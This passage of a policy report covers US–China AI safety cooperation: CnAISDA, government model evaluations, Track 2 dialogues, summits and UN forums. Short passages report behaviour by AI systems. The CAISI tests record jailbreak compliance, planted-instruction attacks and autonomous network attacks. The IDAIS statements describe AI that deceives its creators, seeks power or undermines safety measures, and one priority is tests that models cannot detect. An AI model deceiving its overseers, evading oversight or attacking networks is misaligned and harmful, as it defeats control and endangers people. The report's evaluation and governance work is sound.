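CnAISDA's strongest claim to being a counterpart is its mandate. It describes itself as representing China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world. Fu wrote that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, later confirmed this publicly, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). It remains unclear which part of the government CnAISDA answers to. A foreign institute can reasonably assume that the Chinese government approves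 of its talks with CnAISDA, but not that any particular ministry will act on them.

In October 2025, CnAISDA still had no dedicated employees, budget or Chinese-language website. Its members CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI all evaluate models, so a Western institute would probably have to arrange a joint test with one of them.

That would be difficult with BAAI. In March 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The list doesn't forbid conversation, but it is unclear when a technical conversation becomes a technology transfer, and many American researchers prefer to avoid the risk. CCID raises a different problem for secure handling, because part of its business serves the military industry. CnAISDA has not publicly described any rules for keeping a partner's results confidential from its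 own members.

CnAISDA also lacks the authority to commit anyone. It cannot bind a ministry or order a Chinese developer to submit a model for testing. The American centre isn't in a strong position either. The White House has been taking more control of the centre's staff, and the centre lost two directors in 2026, one of them within days, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of an Associated Press story. A Chinese partner might therefore doubt that Washington's promises would last.

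By July 2026 CnAISDA was describing its work more ambitiously, promising to "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards as well as hold dialogues. But it still called itself a collaborative network and named the same eight founders, and it had not announced a testing team.

### What CnAISDA has done

So far CnAISDA has mainly held meetings. About 60 experts took part in its Paris event, and more than 150 people registered. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, lists foreign participants from universities, think tanks and an industry body but no government safety institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the American institute had been left out of the Paris summit,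 which would explain its absence.

At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July, CnAISDA hosted several panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed how to verify what developers are doing and the dangers that AI agents could pose across whole systems. Elmgren and colleagues think many in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time.

The event also featured a slightly expanded version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Elmgren and colleagues saw it as a bad sign that DeepSeek and some others did not sign this version. A reader disagreed in a comment under their article, arguing that the text was only a work plan for the future and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the original commitments.

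CnAISDA's meeting at WAIC 2026 was closer to the work of a safety institute. On 18 July it held a closed-door evening session on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, where participants discussed how to evaluate models and how countries might recognise each other's standards. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are. Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking.

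More than 70 people attended. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), another account by the Tsinghua institute. The account does not name the embassies or identify the delegates, who may have come from companies or universities. Some foreign officials were clearly willing to listen, but there is no evidence that a Western safety institute sent its testers or agreed to further work.

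### The International Network without China

The International Network grew out of a statement that a group of governments adopted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. China attended the summit but did not join the statement. Individual Chinese experts still took part in some meetings at the Network's San Francisco launch that November.

No government has fully explained why China was left out of the Network. DigiChina reports three theories circulating at the time: China had been too slow to create an institute, the organisers wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the Network as an American effort to standardise model testing within the West and leave China outside. China's absence fits that view, though the membership of Kenya and Singapore doesn't fit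 it very well.

The first theory has become less convincing. China has had a declared counterpart since February 2025, but the Network had the same ten members when it changed its name in December 2025 and when it met in Seoul in July 2026. Neither side has announced a Chinese application or a refusal.

The members have run three joint testing exercises, mostly to find out whether different institutes get the same results. In the first, a pilot, they documented how each had tested a model and compared the effects of their different methods. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, including Inspect, which the British institute developed. The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry.

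The third exercise tested AI agents, focusing on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States, the Network's first chair. Distrust of China is therefore not the only reason the United States has kept its distance from joint testing.

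The Network's purpose has become narrower. Its founders wanted to do research, run tests, agree on how to interpret the results and include countries at every level of development. Since December 2025 it has concentrated on the science of measurement. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and eliciting a model's full capabilities.

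In principle, this technical focus should make it easier to include China, because a method for comparing test scores does not depend on shared political values. Chinese researchers already use some of the members' tools. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, ran its own frontier risk tests with Inspect. Singapore has also worked with BAAI on red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But Chinese institutions cannot help decide the Network's methods or see what its members share in confidence.

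China has built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. No major Western democracy joined, but AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) lists Kenya, a member of the International Network, among the signatories.

### American tests of Chinese models

The American centre has tested Chinese models repeatedly without working with anyone in China. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate them, and it can do so because the developers tend to publish their models' weights. For its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

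| Chinese model | Report published | Capability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
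| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Never refused a task that involved building a cyberattack tool |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks |

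To estimate how far behind a model is, the centre borrows a method from exam scoring. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, then estimates a capability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)), so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The centre converts capability into a score on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a typical task. The centre arrived at "eight months" by finding an older American model, GPT-5, that performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

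The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a software test that the centre had kept private, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen, so the private test is probably the better guide, but outsiders cannot check it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap between the two countries, while the centre's chart showed a widening one. It adds that the centre probably has a political agenda.

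That suspicion is understandable. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek report as a contest between American and "adversary AI". The findings are less one-sided than his statement. The first report found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but the report on V4 Pro mostly found the opposite. DeepSeek's most secure early model was 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in an agent's work, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that publicly known attacks of this kind never succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI would be unlikely to publish that result if it wanted only to discredit Chinese models.

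The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 within a week of its release, before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The result is preliminary because the simulation had no active defenders and the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. A Chinese institute would still want to hear about such a finding early.

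There may be no more such reports for a while. The American centre stopped publishing its research around August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still helped to write guidance in October on incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. But newer Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August, seem to have no public American assessment.

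### The Chinese response

Chinese ministries do not appear to have responded to the evaluations in any detail, but state media have described the competition differently. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. This does not necessarily contradict an American estimate of the gap in months, because when models score above 90 percent on a test, a few points can separate one generation from the next.

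Some commentators reject American security assessments of Chinese AI altogether. In September 2026 the Chinese website Huxiu published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The Chinese editors' introduction to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) describes the alleged threats as a pretext for lobbying the American government to suppress China. Readers who accept that view will probably dismiss even a careful finding about weak safeguards.

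Chinese scientists have objected to exclusion more generally. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* reports that 16 scientific societies condemned "exclusive 'small circles'" in AI research and governance in April 2026. A few weeks earlier, several Chinese scientific groups announced a boycott of a leading international AI conference because its organisers, citing an American sanctions list, had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers.

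## What have unofficial dialogues achieved?

Unofficial dialogues have given American and Chinese experts a common vocabulary for military AI, several joint warnings about extreme risks and a shared agenda for safety research. Their best claim to have influenced governments is that experts from both countries agreed that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi later endorsed the same principle. There is no public evidence that the experts' agreement led to the presidents' endorsement, and most accounts of what the dialogues have achieved come from participants.

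### How a Track 2 dialogue runs

Typically, one institution from each country convenes the talks and a private foundation pays for them. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have relied for funding on the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, the foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group, held four rounds of separate talks with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).

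The participants are mostly former officials, academics, think-tank researchers and people from industry. They usually keep the conversation private and publish only what both sides can accept. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), for example, came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing. Other meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Concordia AI, Carnegie, CISS and others held a July 2025 workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination under this rule, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

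Privacy makes people more candid, but IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* warns that participants could still reveal AI capabilities that their governments want to keep secret.

Former officials who still know people in government can pass a dialogue's findings to an American cabinet secretary. Colin Kahl, who has led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. In China, participants may advise the government, as Xue Lan does, or the hosts may take the whole group to see officials. IST's *Ahead of Beijing* also describes how American experts presented work on detecting early signs of loss of control at conferences in Shanghai and Beijing, then talked with officials in hallways and over meals.

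In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official now at MIT, explained that governments might listen because outsiders can hold the 100-hour dialogues and write the 50-page studies that serving officials have no time for. The officials can then adopt some of the ideas, or none, and deny any connection with the talks. This deniability makes it safer for a government to allow the talks, but it also means that an idea can succeed without any public record of where it came from.

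### Brookings and Tsinghua on military AI

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. The first round took place that October. The teams have met in neutral countries and, during the pandemic, online. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026.

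Chris Meserole, one of the founders on the American side, described the early methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The teams published nothing for the first few years, left time for dinners and side conversations, and exchanged memos before they met. Meserole thought the most useful memos were each side's explanations of how AI systems can fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they may expect China to field unsafe weapons quickly and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. The memos weakened that argument for rushing, but they showed only what the Chinese experts understood, and the Chinese military may act differently.

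The two sides also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about accidents with military AI and took care not to reveal which country had caused them. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, which showed each side what the other feared most.

Their most tangible product is a glossary. In Munich on 18 February 2024 the teams discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared their own government agencies' published definitions rather than trying to negotiate a single definition of each term. The glossary appeared that August, and each side has now released three reports on terminology. Dong Ting of CISS said that working through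 a phrase such as "meaningful human control" helped the teams see where their views of the risks differed. Officials who already struggle with the two meanings of *anquan* could use such a comparison even if they never adopt a common definition.

Chinese participants may not be free to disagree with their government, which would limit what Americans can learn from them. The evidence is mixed. At a public event in January 2025, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals people at most mental work. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that Chinese experts argued fiercely about this. But when a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, none of the Chinese panellists answered. Schneider pointed out that the US government had published its policies on military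 AI, while she was still waiting for comparable statements from the Chinese side.

People may speak more freely in private than at a public webinar, but Chinese participants can go somewhat beyond the official position even in print. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays that CISS published in June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian repeats Beijing's position that China does not seek an AI arms race, then writes that neither country is willing to appear weak in military AI. Xiao stays closer to the official line, calling on Washington to change its mindset without asking the same of Beijing. An American who hears only the official view in an unofficial dialogue can still learn which proposals Beijing might accept, but not whether Chinese experts privately think them wise.

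Edelman responds to such doubts by arguing that the dialogue depends on mutual interest rather than trust. In Geneva in the summer of 2026, after appearing with Xiao at a UN conference on AI and security, he said that neither government trusts the other, but both fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for hacking or biological attacks, and neither wants an accidental war.

This is a good reason to talk, but it is a better reason to share warnings than to exchange promises. Each country gains from a warning about a third party's attack, whatever it thinks of the other. But if both promise to limit their own weapons, each gains by cheating if the other doesn't. Lu said that when governments agreed on norms for behaviour in cyberspace, they could not easily check whether others were following them, so they accused each other of breaking them.

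The wider relationship also slows the talks. Xiao said that new sanctions made meetings harder and that political tension had limited what the dialogue could achieve. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said that some rounds seemed to produce nothing and others made sudden progress.

### One case: human control of nuclear launch decisions

The two teams discussed nuclear weapons early. Schneider recalled that their first attempt at scenarios included one about AI and nuclear use, although she had wondered whether the teams were ready for it.

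By spring 2024 the participants had agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published before the official talks in Geneva that May, states this position. Biden and Xi did not endorse the principle until they met in Lima in November 2024.

Participants and their supporters have described the link between the dialogue and the presidents' decision in different ways. In January 2025, Kahl said cautiously that the area of agreement had emerged in the dialogue and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. At the same event, Forrest, whose foundation had helped fund the talks, gave the glossary much of the credit. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, stating that five years of these discussions laid the groundwork for the decision.

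In the June 2026 collection, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, attributes the Lima agreement simply to the two leaders. He says expert consensus can eventually support official talks but doesn't claim that it did so here. This is weak evidence against the Brookings account, since a Chinese scholar has good reason to give Xi the credit.

Neither government has published evidence that would establish the connection, such as a briefing paper that carried the experts' wording into government or testimony from an official who used it. The idea may also have come from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so the Biden administration did not need Brookings to suggest it. Plausibly, the dialogue helped more in Beijing, by showing that Chinese security experts could accept the principle, but this is a guess.

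The principle is also narrower than it sounds. Qi argues that AI can influence a nuclear decision at many points, for example through the intelligence leaders receive or the options their staff recommend. A president could therefore make the final decision personally and still depend on a faulty AI system. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He suggests examining these systems step by step to find specific risks, and asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle. He also wants Track 2 participants to consider which other strategic weapons the principle should cover.

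The experts were less successful in preparing the official talks. A contributor to China-US Focus wrote that unofficial dialogues had laid an important foundation for them, and Brookings had hoped that its quiet work would give the governments confidence to deal with each other directly. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion in Geneva candid and constructive. But Hass later described the meeting as "shambolic", because the two delegations had arrived with different expectations about the agenda, despite nearly five years of expert talks.

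### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more public. The discussions are private, but each meeting ends with a statement that participants sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, all prominent computer scientists, started the series in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, led by Fynn Heide, organises it. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers that Heide co-wrote, presents such meetings as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks.

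| Meeting | What the statement called for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe |
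| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

The Beijing statement proposed banning the development of AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice the scientists suggested how governments could enforce such limits. According to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross a red line, and countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards.

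The Shanghai statement is more urgent. It says that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. Its red lines are actions that an AI system must never take. It calls for an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and for governments to require safety tests and monitoring before and after release.

The scientists presented their statements to senior officials after both meetings in China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but this is the organisers' own account. The account describes no comparable meeting with American officials.

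That summer the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, one of the participants in Shanghai, also met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and later a vice minister of science. According to Concordia AI, the official readouts did not specify which AI risks they had discussed. The meetings show that a foreign scientist can put his concerns to someone near the top of the Chinese system, but not that the red lines influenced leaders at that level.

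The London statement is the most specific. It predicts that groups with very few resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and recommends that governments and developers agree on capability thresholds, backed by a legal compact. A model that crossed a threshold would have to be tested before release, and the developer might have to delay it while trusted defenders repaired the flaws it could exploit. To reduce biological risks, the statement calls for developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous material out of the training data, and for governments to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The scientists focused on attacks by outsiders, a danger that officials in both countries already say they fear. The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

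A critic could reply that many of the same people keep signing these statements. Of the 32 people listed as signing in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement, and six had signed all three. The statements are therefore weak evidence of how many Chinese or Western scientists would reject the red lines.

Meserole said the personal relationships his group had built before the pandemic helped it carry on when meetings moved online. The Shanghai statement also brought in some useful newcomers, including a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun and two people from CAICT. They are closer to the everyday work of Chinese developers than most professors are. But so far, neither Washington nor Beijing has made the red lines binding.

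### Company talks in Geneva

In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The companies sent scientists and policy staff, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. They discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. One negotiator said the organisers had briefed the White House and officials in Britain and China beforehand, according to the summary in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

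The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, brought the two sides together, but ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Their absence was a serious gap, because a Tsinghua professor could compare ideas with an OpenAI researcher but could not promise that Baidu would run a particular safety test. The participants published no joint text, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company changed its practices because of the talks.

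The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that international industry groups invite Chinese companies into their existing discussions or set up separate talks with them. Singapore has since gone some way towards this. Its 2026 research agenda had contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

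### Singapore as a go-between

Singapore's agenda comes from the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a conference it hosted in April 2025 and May 2026. Each meeting produced a report on research priorities. The first, *Singapore Consensus* (2025), has three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Its planning committee included Xue and Zhang of Tsinghua, as well as Bengio, Russell, and MIT's Max Tegmark. Six of the committee's eight members had signed at least one IDAIS statement.

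The second edition, from July 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It adds a fourth part on preparing society for failures and misuse, because recent incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. One of its priorities is to develop tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. For each principle, it compares several governments' approaches, including those of the United States and China.

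The contributors are perhaps more remarkable than the recommendations. They include staff from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the American centre is listed. Because serving officials are involved, the dialogue is closer to Track 1.5 than Track 2. Singapore gives Chinese testers a rare chance to work on a common text with their foreign counterparts.

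Singapore can play this role because it has working relationships with both sides. It belongs to the International Network and has tested models with BAAI. Its media development authority runs the project's secretariat with people from Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The head of Singapore's safety institute also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice.

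The agreement was relatively easy to reach because it requires no concessions. It covers research topics rather than limits on AI, and it leaves out sensitive commercial knowledge. A Chinese laboratory and a Western institute can both endorse better tests for loss of control without sharing any results.

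## Have AI summits and UN forums brought the two sides together?

Chinese and Western officials have met regularly at summits and UN meetings and have often endorsed the same general principles on AI, but this has rarely led to official cooperation. Scientists and research institutes have gained more, because the meetings gave Chinese experts a reason to organise and foreign colleagues to work with. The meetings have also exposed divisions among Western governments. Since 2025 the United States has rejected several texts that China and most of Europe accepted.

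### From Bletchley to New Delhi

China sent officials to all four of the main AI summits, but their rank and their willingness to sign varied.

| Summit | Chinese representation | Main text | What followed with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Vice minister of science and technology | Declaration on frontier AI risks, signed by China, the United States, Britain and the EU | Chinese experts advised on the International AI Safety Report |
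| Seoul, May 2024 | Officials at the ministers' meeting only | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU, without China | Three Chinese companies had signed the summit's safety commitments by February 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice premier, as Xi's special representative | Statement mainly on AI development, signed by China and the EU but not the United States or Britain | Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA |
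| New Delhi, February 2026 | Delegation of lower rank than in Paris | Voluntary declaration, endorsed by China and the United States | Little visible contact between officials |

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, divided his party by inviting China to the Bletchley summit. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

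Sunak compromised by including China on only the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening on 1 November 2023, and China signed the summit's declaration that day. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to keep working on the problem together. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and company heads. Ten countries and the EU agreed there with leading developers that governments should have a role in testing models before release.

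Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, authorised official AI talks. The summit probably didn't cause this, since the two governments were already preparing the leaders' meeting. The safety report is easier to credit to the summit, where Britain commissioned it.

In Seoul, leaders met online without China on the first day, and Chinese officials joined the ministers on the second. The ministers' statement was more specific than the Bletchley text, and its signatories promised to work towards common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps people build chemical weapons or that can evade human oversight. China did not sign, perhaps because it disliked the detail or preferred to negotiate such things at the UN, where it has more allies.

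Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, went further than its government by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris summit. Geopolitechs noted that the organisers added the two companies' names to a website two days before the summit opened, without announcing it.

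According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the Seoul commitments may also have influenced similar commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed that December, though the Chinese version puts less emphasis on risk thresholds. When CAICT asked the companies how they were carrying out their commitments, it referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both frameworks date from 2023, so Chinese companies could have copied them without a summit.

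Beijing sent a much more senior representative to the Paris summit than before. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, attended on Xi's behalf. Chinese leaders seem to have been looking for international platforms on AI that winter, so this was not necessarily a response to the summit itself. Three weeks before the summit, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, had warned against disorderly competition in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Concordia AI reports that he called it a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect.

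Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, supported the Paris statement, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. The United States and Britain were the main countries to refuse, for almost opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did too little on national security. China's signature is therefore weak evidence of its position on catastrophic risk. Concordia AI observes that the summit mainly promoted development and produced no concrete safety measures like those at Bletchley and Seoul.

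Some Chinese visitors were shocked by Vance's attack on European regulation, because they had assumed Washington and Brussels agreed. A few saw a chance for China and the EU to work together, but Geopolitechs found most were sceptical. The official delegation kept a low profile. The main Chinese initiative in Paris was the launch of CnAISDA. The summit probably made a difference to the launch, because it gave the competing Chinese groups a deadline and a foreign audience.

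New Delhi's summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, which made it harder for Chinese delegates to attend. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI. The United States and China both still endorsed the summit's declaration, which was easy to do because its commitments were voluntary. Safety had moved to side sessions. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises one in which Yoshua Bengio told Singapore's digital minister and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute that autonomous agents were a key emerging risk.

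### The military summits

A separate series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has lost support, contrary to what its founders wanted. In The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a non-binding call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

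Two months after China declined the Seoul blueprint, Xi accepted a similar principle on nuclear weapons when he met Biden in Lima. Other governments largely write the multilateral texts that China is asked to accept, whereas in Lima Xi could agree on a single sentence as the American president's equal, which seems to have mattered more to him.

### The United Nations

China has consistently called the UN the right place to govern AI, and the United States was briefly willing to work with China there. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, also without a vote, and the United States co-sponsored it.

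The exchange was polite but committed neither side to much, since neither resolution is binding and both leave out military AI. It took place in the year between the presidents' meetings in Woodside and Lima, when both were trying to steady relations, and the official talks in Geneva fell between the two resolutions. Diplomats in New York had to negotiate the wording, so the two sides had some contact there, but the decision to cooperate probably came from Washington and Beijing.

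That cooperation did not last after the change of government in Washington. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025). China had called for the early launch of both. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. An American diplomat called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

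Little of what the Panel has done so far looks like overreach. Its members serve in a personal capacity and include two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, and two Americans. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The Panel's preliminary report, presented to governments in July 2026, makes no policy recommendations because the co-chairs feared that these would politicise the evidence. Washington may be less worried about this report than about what later ones could be used to justify.

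*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and discussion summary from the Brookings Institution, summarises the Panel's main findings, which concern both powers directly. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The length of software tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The Panel also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

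The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, but neither China nor the United States sent a senior figure. Jia Guide, ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke for China, and Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States. Roberto Viola, a director-general at the European Commission, spoke for the EU.

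The three speakers hardly addressed the same subject. Strickland talked about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Viola wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Jia spoke about helping poorer countries and said they should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This was a fairly open criticism of American pressure.

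Jia's priorities matched those of many other governments. In the months before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A Western diplomat who goes to the UN to discuss loss of control will therefore find China closer to the majority of governments, at least on which topics should come first.

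The Dialogue led to no known agreement between Chinese and Western officials, but CAICT used another UN event in Geneva that week to invite foreign organisations to pool their methods for evaluating models. It would probably have made the offer elsewhere if the UN had not met, since Chinese institutes had been proposing joint testing standards for at least a year. The future of these UN forums is also uncertain, because the Assembly gave the Panel three years and has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

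### The International AI Safety Report

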